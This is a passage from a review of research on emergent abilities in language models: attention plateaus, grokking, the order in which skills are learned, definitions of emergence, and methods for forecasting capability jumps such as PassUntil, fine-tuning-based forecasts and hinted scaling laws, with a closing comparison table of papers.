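Attention little more than doubles in the first 80% of this period and grows more than tenfold in the last 4%, so the loss curve has a long plateau followed by a steep drop. In Zucchet and colleagues' simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d, so doubling the sequence length doubled the length of the plateau.

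Repetition shortens the plateau, whether it occurs within a sequence or across training examples. If the relevant vector appears B times in a sequence, it gets B times as much attention from the start, and the plateau is B times shorter. Repetition across examples means putting the same vector in the relevant position in a fraction p of them. The network quickly learns to transform that vector, which is enough to start the shift in attention, and this shift helps it learn to transform all the others. With 64 dimensions and a p of 0.2, the formula gives a plateau 44% shorter, and the gain also appears on test data without repetition.

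Ordinary transformers behaved similarly, though the plateau depended on sequence length and dimension in somewhat different proportions. Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a recall task, in which the model is given a list of paired symbols and then one symbol from the list, and must output its partner. Models usually solve this with an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long, perhaps because two layers have to learn sparse attention together. Repetition within a list made learning four times as fast, and repetition across examples made it twice as fast.

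Too much repetition did harm. When a symbol occurs several times in a list, a model can often succeed by choosing its most frequent partner, but this shortcut fails on lists without repeats. The benefit of repetition is also temporary, because varied data gives better results in the long run.

### Grokking

In some runs with heavy repetition, accuracy on new lists began to rise only very late in training, as it does in grokking. Researchers first described grokking in small networks that learned arithmetic tables, such as addition with numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks suddenly became accurate on the rest of the table long after they had learned the training examples.

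A common explanation is that memorizing and generalizing compete. Memorizing is easy to learn, but each additional example requires larger weights. A general rule takes longer to find, but the weights it needs don't grow with the number of examples. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, so once the network has both solutions, the penalty pushes it toward the one that needs smaller weights.

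Suppose memorizing takes one unit per example and the rule takes 500 units in total. With 300 examples, memorizing takes fewer units, so nothing pushes the network to switch. With 2,000 examples, the rule takes fewer, so training gradually strengthens it while the memorized answers fade. Accuracy on new examples jumps once the rule dominates. Training loss stays close to zero throughout and barely reflects the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this "hidden progress".

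Grokking in this sense is unlikely during pretraining. Arora and Goyal note that language models often read each piece of their training text only once or a few times, so they do about as well on new text as on the text they trained on. There is then little gap between the two for a model to close suddenly. Grokking is more plausible when training repeats a small set of examples many times. Induction heads and the attention patterns in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments differ from grokking because the training loss itself drops when they form.

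### Transplanting attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* applies the attention explanation to pretrained models. For each Pythia run, the researchers searched the 154 saved checkpoints for the first one whose most probable next token was correct. On a sequence-repetition test, runs of the same model size reached this point at widely different training steps, and larger models reached it earlier on average.

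The probability of the right token stayed very low up to that point and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create this jump. But most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

The researchers then took the attention patterns of selected heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, changing nothing else. With 16 heads patched, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, but no single head was enough. On the repetition test, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues had described. Patching also worked on two other tests of in-context repetition and pattern completion, and on a test where the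 model must identify who receives something. For example, after reading that Henry and Phil were at the harbour and that Henry gave a basket to someone, the model should answer "Phil".

The earlier model could evidently do the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention. But patching brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, and the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success.

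Experiments on artificial data give stronger support. In one, a transformer had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it learned the task almost at once, so the difficulty lay in learning which cells to attend to.

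These experiments also suggest why size matters. Adding attention heads consistently improved learning, and the researchers propose that each head searches for the pattern separately. If each head had a 1% chance of finding the right pattern before training ended, a model with 8 heads would succeed 8% of the time, one with 100 heads 63%, and one with 400 heads 98%. The success rate would then rise with model size, and any single series of models would show a sudden jump, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The explanation remains untested at the sizes where Wei and colleagues saw their jumps.

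### A stable order of learning

Abilities may arrive at random times, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that their order is fairly stable. They propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, that models acquire skills in a consistent order, with simple skills coming before the combinations built from them.

They tested it with 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word into capitals, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They ran the tasks on checkpoints of ten models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they noted when accuracy on each task first passed 80%, then compared the resulting task orders.

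Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models first learned to copy and to work out what a pronoun refers to in simple cases. They then learned to change letter case, form plurals and verb endings, and translate single words, in roughly that order. They learned the hardest tasks last or not at all.

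Part of that correlation comes from tasks that a model never learned. Liu and colleagues placed these at the end of that model's order, and scores on most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout. If every model failed to learn the same fifth of the tasks and learned the rest in random order, the correlation would still be about 0.5. The average of 0.81 is well above that, but it overstates how closely the models agree on the order of the tasks they did learn.

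The agreement also depends on the definition of success. When Liu and colleagues instead measured when a model first reached half of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They reasonably consider the fixed threshold more meaningful, because a model whose best score is 10% reaches half of it at 5%, long before it can do the task. But a fixed threshold orders tasks by when they become reliable, whether or not the improvement was sudden, so the study gives no direct evidence of abruptness.

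Composite tasks emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases a composite task emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved giving the first letter of something. A composite task can be easier than its components if it requires less. For instance, giving the first letter of a French translation doesn't require spelling the whole word, and many English words begin with the same letter as their French translations.

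A network's internal activity also reflects the order. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged the network's activity at the point where it starts to answer, using prompts it got right. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. They used these similarities to reconstruct how accuracy on a composite task changed during training, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they based the reconstruction only on simple tasks, the typical error for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 rose from 7 to 21 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore share something that their components don't capture, perhaps the skill of chaining operations.

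### How random timing and a stable order fit together

The two findings are compatible if the timing of abilities varies more between tasks than between training runs. Suppose one ability typically appears after 10 billion tokens and another after 100 billion, and chance can halve or double either figure. The first then appears after 5 to 20 billion tokens and the second after 50 to 200 billion, so their order never changes. If the typical figures are 100 and 120 billion, either ability is nearly equally likely to appear first. The order of many widely spaced tasks will therefore look stable even though the timing of each one is random. A correlation of 0.81 is about what we would expect if the random spread in a task's timing were half as wide as the spread between tasks.

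Some delays also affect every task at once. If one run learns everything 30% more slowly than another, it learns each task later but in the same order. The order can also stay stable because some skills depend on others. For example, a model can't complete a repeated sequence until it can track which token came before which.

The artificial tasks in the Pythia paper support this reading. In one of them, a transformer had to learn 16 rules, each about which three digits to attend to. The rules were equally complex, so runs with different random seeds learned them in different orders.

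It is less clear why the order is stable in real models. Liu and colleagues emphasize that complex skills build on simple ones, but simple operations are also more common in text. Michaud and colleagues' theory would predict a consistent order from frequency alone, even if no skill depended on another. One could test these explanations by finding composite operations that are more common in training text than one of their components, and checking whether models learn the composite or that component first.

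Neither study tested many tasks on many runs of the same model. Running Liu and colleagues' tasks on the ten Pythia runs of one size would show directly how much of the order stays the same when the random seed changes. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 additional Pythia runs that found consistent phases of learning across seeds, which suggests that much of the order would hold.

### Emergence as a simpler description

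All of these studies treat an ability as emergent because of how its score changes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this is the wrong test. In physics, emergence means that a system has become organized so that a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. The change needn't be abrupt or surprising. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if researchers can find a similarly reduced description inside the network that explains the behaviour.

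"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" asks for more evidence of emergence in language models than in crystals or fluids. A crystal gets its structure from many identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas a language model gets its structure from an enormous body of text, and training adjusts every parameter individually. Impressive behaviour may therefore reflect only how much the model absorbed, even if it appears suddenly. A computer program may also do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing piece, and the paper would not call the result emergent.

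They list five conditions and say that at least some should hold. Induction heads are among the best-understood circuits in language models, so they make a good test case.

| Condition | What it asks for | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components lead to a new organization with a simpler description | Partly met: the circuit needs two layers, but further size isn't necessary |
| Criticality | A rapid change to a new organization | Met, over the course of training |
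| Compression | The network makes use of a compressed representation | Met: one rule replaces a list of token pairs |
| Novel bases | The network finds an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Not shown |
| Generalization | What the network learned for one task helps with others | Partly met: the heads work on random tokens and contribute to some more abstract patterns |

A list of which tokens tend to follow which would need about 2.5 billion entries, one for each ordered pair in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The rule "find the last occurrence of the current token and copy what came next" fits in a sentence, and it predicts how the model will continue a repeated random sequence without using the model's weights.

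Berti and colleagues turn the demand into three questions: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit is enough to predict the behaviour without the details of the weights. Induction heads do well on all three for copying in small models. They fail the third for in-context learning in general, because nobody can predict from the copying rule how well GPT-3 will add three-digit numbers after seeing a few solved examples. Copying in small models therefore counts as emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, but induction heads don't settle whether few-shot arithmetic does.

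The case for other candidates is weaker. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. A later study found that this representation looked more like a large collection of separate shortcuts than a compact model. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose its moves.

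### The case for judging by behaviour

Anyone who can query a model can apply a definition based on behaviour, whereas searching for an internal mechanism requires access to the weights, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. A behavioural definition also gives an answer now. Berti and colleagues point out that nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for a mechanism, so the status of these abilities is unknown under Krakauer and colleagues' definition. Even if the mechanisms exist, it could stay unknown for years because the tools are inadequate.

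The two definitions also serve different purposes. A harmful ability that appears without warning is equally dangerous whether its mechanism is neat or messy. Krakauer and colleagues' definition is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe to release. It would include a slow, expected ability with a neat mechanism but exclude a sudden, harmful one with a messy mechanism.

Their strongest point against relying on behaviour is that a score can't show what a model has learned. A model may do well because it memorized similar questions or found a shortcut, and the ability may then disappear when the questions change. For example, the jump in MMLU scores is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, whatever its cause. But if Zhao and colleagues are right that models had merely learned to answer in the required form, the jump is weak evidence of what they know about law or history. More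 benchmark scores of the same kind wouldn't show whether this is what happened, but comparing the network's internal activity before and after the jump might.

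## Can the jumps be forecast?

Wei and colleagues called emergent abilities unpredictable because there is no trend to extend when models all score at chance. Researchers can test this claim by using small models to predict how well a larger one will do on a task. In most studies that have tried this, including Wu and Lo's, the larger model already existed, and the researchers left its results out of the fit. Such tests are useful but weaker than real forecasts, because researchers who can see the outcome may choose a formula that happens to match it.

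### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before GPT-4 finished training. For pretraining loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made this forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the forecast closely matched the final loss.

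The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write a Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(mean of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in compute. A pass rate of 1% then becomes 10%, 32% and 56% over three such increases. The pass rate seems to take off, but the quantity that OpenAI extrapolated falls by the same factor each time.

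OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI graphed the result for one group and didn't give a number for the error.

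The fit used only problems that every small model had solved at least once, given enough attempts, because OpenAI couldn't measure lower pass rates. The small models therefore already had some of the ability. OpenAI also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which can differ a lot from the ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 81%, the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 9%, while the ordinary average is 41%.

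In another task, Hindsight Neglect from the Inverse Scaling Prize, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

### Measuring very low success rates

If a model gets one question in 10,000 right, it will score zero on a 100-question test about 99 times out of 100, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.99. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts.

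*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PassUntil, which samples a model's answers to a question until r are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Sampling stops after about 100,000 attempts if the model keeps failing.

Estimates based on a single success are noisy and, on average, too high. If K is the number of attempts up to the first success and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average of 1/K over many questions is about nine times the true rate, because a few early successes raise the average so much. Waiting for a second success lowers the average estimate to twice the true rate. The excess is smaller at higher success rates, so it mostly affects the smallest models.

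Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest. Their formula, exp(−cN^(−α)), is essentially the one that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match in 2023. Hu and colleagues fitted it first to the average over all questions, and then to each question separately. In the second version, where small models had too few successes, they used those models' loss on the correct answer instead.

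| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the best of these eight results. The worst forecast was off by 21% of the actual rate. On the film task, a standard example of an emergent ability, the question-by-question forecast was 19% too high, which is still useful for a success rate that an ordinary test could hardly distinguish from zero.

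The forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and, because Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute. Its success rates were also 6% or lower, so the forecasts cover only the start of the rise. PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will soon pass any question by chance.

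### Abilities that outrun their scaling law

Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as an unfamiliar date format. On five, the success rate grew faster than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, some small models never succeeded, so there were too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

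Hu and colleagues suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model contains several circuits that can solve the task, and one that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly. Having many steps in a task doesn't explain the acceleration, because they prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, as the hardest step increasingly limits performance.

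In the invented example below, each row doubles the model's size, and the model uses whichever of two circuits has the higher success rate. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls by a tenth per row for the first circuit and by half for the second.

| Relative size | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | under 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 2.7% |
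| 4 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 7.3% | 36.8% | 36.8% |

The formula fits the first three models perfectly, but it gives a forecast of 7.3% for the largest model, which scores 36.8%. Measuring the overall success rate more precisely wouldn't help, because the second circuit doesn't affect that rate until it takes over from the first.

Hu and colleagues fitted their two-circuit formula to results from the five tasks but didn't use it to predict anything. It matched the data better than the simple formula, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, so the better match is weak evidence that the circuits exist.

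### From compute to loss to score

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, object that PassUntil needs an enormous amount of sampling. They instead predict pretraining loss from compute, then task performance from loss. Loss falls with compute even while task scores stay at chance, so models that score at chance still provide useful data for the first step.

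They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a power law from compute to loss. They then fitted a straight line from loss to score, using checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance. For example, checkpoints might score 30% at a loss of 2.3 and 40% at 2.2. If the power law predicts a loss of 2.0 for a larger model, the line gives a score of 60%.

On six benchmarks, including HumanEval and the reading test RACE, the forecasts were within 5% of the actual score for a model with 7 billion parameters and within 10% for one with 13 billion. The smaller model used about 5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, and the larger one used about 10 times as much. Predicting scores directly from compute was much less accurate.

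*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Direct formulas predicted larger models' scores better than formulas that went through loss, even though the loss-based formulas often fitted the small models more closely. The paper attributes this to compounding errors. In the example above, an error of 0.03 in the predicted loss shifts the score by three points, and any error in the line adds to that. The direct formula has only two constants, and the experiments included models with up to 17 billion parameters. The two studies used different direct formulas, so their disagreement may be due more to those formulas than to the usefulness of predicting through loss.

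The second step is the weak point in forecasting a jump. If every checkpoint scores at chance, there is no trend to fit, which is the same problem Du and colleagues had at their loss threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) partly avoids this problem by using small models for the first step and adding older, larger models for the second. Its forecast spans four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimates the performance of the largest Llama 3 model.

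Borrowing a fit from other models works only if loss and score have the same relationship in both sets of models. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined power laws that link a model's loss on one text to its loss on another. These laws held across architectures and training settings, but their constants depended mainly on the pretraining data. A developer who changes the data may therefore have to refit the relationship between loss and score. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports that this relationship can also vary with model size and with the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of parameter updates during training.

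### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A year after the 2023 mirage paper, its first author, Schaeffer, returned to the problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces each step in turning a model's probabilities into an accuracy score, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

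The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right option. Removing the logarithm gives that option's probability among all possible continuations. The model may put much of its probability on text that isn't one of the listed options, so the tester divides by the total probability of those options. The tester then picks the option with the largest share.

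The table works through this for one question and four invented models of increasing size.

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Right option's share | Brier score (lower is better) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | 33% | 0.71 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 50% | 0.38 | Right |
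| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 40% | 0.62 | Wrong |

The probability of the right option rises with every model, and a forecaster could extend that trend. The chosen answer switches back and forth because it also depends on the probability of the most likely wrong option. The Brier score also goes up and down, even though it gives partial credit.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score at each step of its calculation followed compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Removing the logarithm left rank correlations unchanged. Dividing the probability by the total for the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score then made little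 difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

This qualifies the hope, raised by the mirage paper, that a smoother metric would make abilities predictable. The Brier score smoothed LaMDA's curves, but it can't restore the information that the third step removes. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. These probabilities usually rise with that of the right option, so there may be a trend to forecast from. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones can still vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody had shown that such forecasts work.

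However, the correlations are for single questions, and most users want to forecast the average over a whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of the wrong options don't cancel out in the average, but they didn't measure how much this reduces the accuracy of forecasts. Chen and colleagues' forecasts for three multiple-choice tests were within 10%, so the effect can be small once models score clearly above chance.

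### Fine-tuning small models to move the jump

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address the harder case in which every available model scores at chance. Models fine-tuned on examples of a task start to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given few-shot prompts, and the jump comes earlier with more fine-tuning examples. The researchers can use this shift to estimate where the jump will occur without fine-tuning.

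They describe performance with a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is pretraining loss, B is the score before the jump, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which it begins. Their emergence law describes how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast the jump under ordinary prompting, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

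They fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if the loss it predicted for the jump was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed.

| Test | Compute at the jump, relative to the best checkpoint needed |
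|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The tolerance is large compared with how far ahead the forecasts reach. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about twice as many parameters, so a forecast could be off by a factor of two in parameters and still count as a success. Many of the forecasts were closer than that. On GSM8K, though, one attempt narrowly failed despite using more compute than the earliest success, which suggests that noise affects exactly how far ahead a forecast can reach.

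The method also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would rise above chance on MMLU earlier than the first. A developer could use such a prediction to choose training data before paying to train a large model.

Snell and colleagues then tried APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 0.16% right. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never released one that large. The forecast also covers only where the rise begins, not how good a larger model would become.

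### Giving small models hints

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a test easier by giving the model part of the solution, then work out how it would do without help. The hint can be the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the smaller model writes.

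Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints became stronger, even for models that scored almost zero without them. A stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. Suppose revealing another tenth of the solution helps as much as tripling the compute. If a model gets 20% right when given four tenths of each solution, a model with 81 times the compute should get about 20% right with no hint.

Van Adrichem and colleagues turned this into a formula:

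accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or parameter count, H is the strength of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that have not yet started to improve, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Once all the constants have been fitted to small models, setting H to zero gives a prediction of how a larger model will do on the original test.

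One test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations got at most 2% right without hints. A forecast based only on models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, using their scores with hints from a stronger model, came within three points of the largest model's score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with a hundred times more compute.

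Ordinary curves can also overestimate performance. Fitted to only two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on the AIME mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. The forecast from hints was off by three percentage points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

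Some hints work better than others. On Delphi, forecasts from partly hidden solutions were too low and forecasts from the beginnings of solutions were too high, so much of their average's accuracy came from the errors cancelling. Hints from a stronger model avoided this problem, but that model had to use the same tokens as the one being forecast. When van Adrichem and colleagues used the largest available model of the same family to provide the hints, the forecasts were poor.

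Averaging over several random seeds at most model sizes also reduced the mean error on Delphi, from 10.2 points with the original single runs to 3.3. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that one run per size can give a misleading curve.

These tests used models that already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after seeing how accuracy varied across the full range of sizes. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem. These solutions are available for school mathematics, but the method can't forecast performance on problems that nobody has solved.

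### Learning from earlier results

Another approach is to look for patterns in earlier models' results. Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering six model families and 313 tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, parameter count, task and number of solved examples in the prompt.

On results held out at random, the network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores, with a typical error below 5 points. It did nearly as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent (94%) as on the others (95%). Modified arithmetic, one of the best-known jumps, was among the five most predictable tasks.

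Most of these predictions fill gaps between known results. If the network was trained on a model's scores with one and with three solved examples, the score with two is easy to predict. If the training data include GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, the network can predict a jump for a similar model. In a harder test, Ye and colleagues held out all the results of certain model families on certain tasks, and the share of variation in scores that the network explained fell to 86%. The network often predicted scores that were too high, and it predicted some jumps that never happened. Its success shows that jumps follow patterns across model families, but those patterns are little help in predicting a jump that no model has yet made.

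In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related pretraining loss to scores, to see how often a simple trend exists. On 18 of them (39%), the scores followed a simple curve closely. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

The trend could also depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and improved steadily in another, although both trained models on the same text. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer options, among other things. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the text used to measure loss determined which of two training texts appeared to produce the better models.

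The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Some of the irregular curves may also turn out to be regular with more data. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but it did in another study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues still show that a developer can't assume a new task will follow a regular trend without checking, which is impossible when all small models score at chance on the task.

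Training after pretraining makes forecasts even less certain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after such training, given their pretraining compute. For someone worried about a dangerous ability, that upper range is more useful than a typical model's score.

### How far ahead, and how long beforehand

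The table compares the main forecasts of task performance by their reach, which is the target model's training compute divided by that of the largest model used to fit the forecast.

| Forecast | Reach | Small models' scores on the task | Error | Registered beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | At least 1,000 | Above zero on every problem used | Small for most groups, no figure given | Yes |
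| PassUntil, 2.4-billion-parameter model | 2.6 | Close to zero, but measurable | 0.05% to 21% of the actual rate | None reported |
| Compute to loss to score, 13-billion-parameter model | 10 | Above chance at some checkpoints | Within 10% of the actual score | None reported |
| Fine-tuning, start of the rise on four tests | 1.9 to 4.3 | At or near chance | Within 0.1 of the actual loss | No |
| Hints, largest Delphi model on GSM8K | 1,000 | 0.5% to 2% | Within 3 points | No |

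The forecasts that reached furthest ahead relied on information that ordinary test scores don't provide. OpenAI used many attempts at problems that small models could sometimes solve, and van Adrichem and colleagues used worked solutions. When small models were at chance and the researchers had only fine-tuning to go on, they could forecast across at most about a fourfold increase in training compute, too little for a developer who increases compute tenfold between models.

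Preregistered forecasts remain rare, but the Delphi team made one for pretraining loss. Marin's model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports an error of 0.2% for a training run with 300 times the compute used for the forecast. The same process produces forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but the page gives no errors for those.

The registered forecasts with published results, for GPT-4 and Delphi, cover either pretraining loss or performance on problems that smaller models could already solve some of the time. A registered forecast of a jump on a task where every existing model scores at chance would be a much harder test of Wei and colleagues' claim.

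## The papers side by side: tasks, models, hypotheses and stated limitations

The table compares twelve of the main papers. The last column lists limitations that the researchers state themselves, except where a dagger (†) marks one that Berti and colleagues raise in their review. M and B stand for million and billion parameters.

| Paper | Question | Tasks | Models | Horizontal axis | Hypothesis | Limitations |
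|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | How can abilities jump while loss falls smoothly? | Three-digit addition, MMLU, short programs | GPT-3, Gopher and Google models, up to 280B | Parameters | Each task is a tiny part of what a model predicts | Unknown how often, when or why jumps occur |
| Srivastava and colleagues | What can models do, and how does size change it? | More than 200 BIG-Bench tasks | GPT-3, PaLM and BIG-G, 2M to 540B | Parameters | Jumps go with many steps or brittle metrics | Some jumps disappear with partial credit |
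| Wei and colleagues | Which abilities do only larger models have? | BIG-Bench, MMLU, TruthfulQA, Word in Context and others | Five main families, up to 540B | Training compute, parameters, perplexity | Some abilities appear only above a threshold of scale | Causes unexplained; thresholds may fall with better training; no single measure captures scale |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023 | Does the choice of metric create jumps? | Two arithmetic tasks, BIG-Bench, image tasks | Four GPT-3 sizes, LaMDA, small vision networks | Parameters | All-or-nothing metrics turn steady improvement into jumps | False simplifying assumptions; many models closed; real jumps remain possible |
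| Lu and colleagues | What can models do without solved examples? | 22 tasks, some from BIG-Bench | GPT-3, T5, LLaMA, Falcon | Model size | In-context learning explains most jumps | Newer models do far better† |
| Hu and colleagues | Can heavy sampling make jumps predictable? | HumanEval, films from emojis, dates, eight pattern tasks | Two series, 30M to 2.4B | Parameters | Small models improve at success rates too low for ordinary tests | No multiple choice; random sampling only; small models† |
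| Du and colleagues | Does pretraining loss determine ability? | Twelve English and Chinese tests, including MMLU | Three main models, 1.5B to 32B, and 28 smaller ones | Pretraining loss | Some tasks have a loss threshold | Further thresholds not guaranteed; correlation only†; narrow range† |
| Wu and Lo | Do easy and hard questions scale differently? | MMLU, Persian questions, arithmetic | Existing models | Scale | Opposite trends cancel, then easy questions improve again | Mainly multiple choice†; relies on past results† |
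| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024 | Why are scores harder to predict than loss? | Twelve multiple-choice tests | Five families | Training compute | Shifting probabilities of wrong options weaken the link with compute | Multiple choice only† |
| Snell and colleagues | Can fine-tuning show where a jump will come? | MMLU, GSM8K, CoLA, CommonsenseQA, APPS | OpenLLaMA, 3B to 13B, and Llama 2 | Pretraining loss | Fine-tuning brings the jump forward by a predictable amount | Fourfold reach†; unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or speeds up its growth† |
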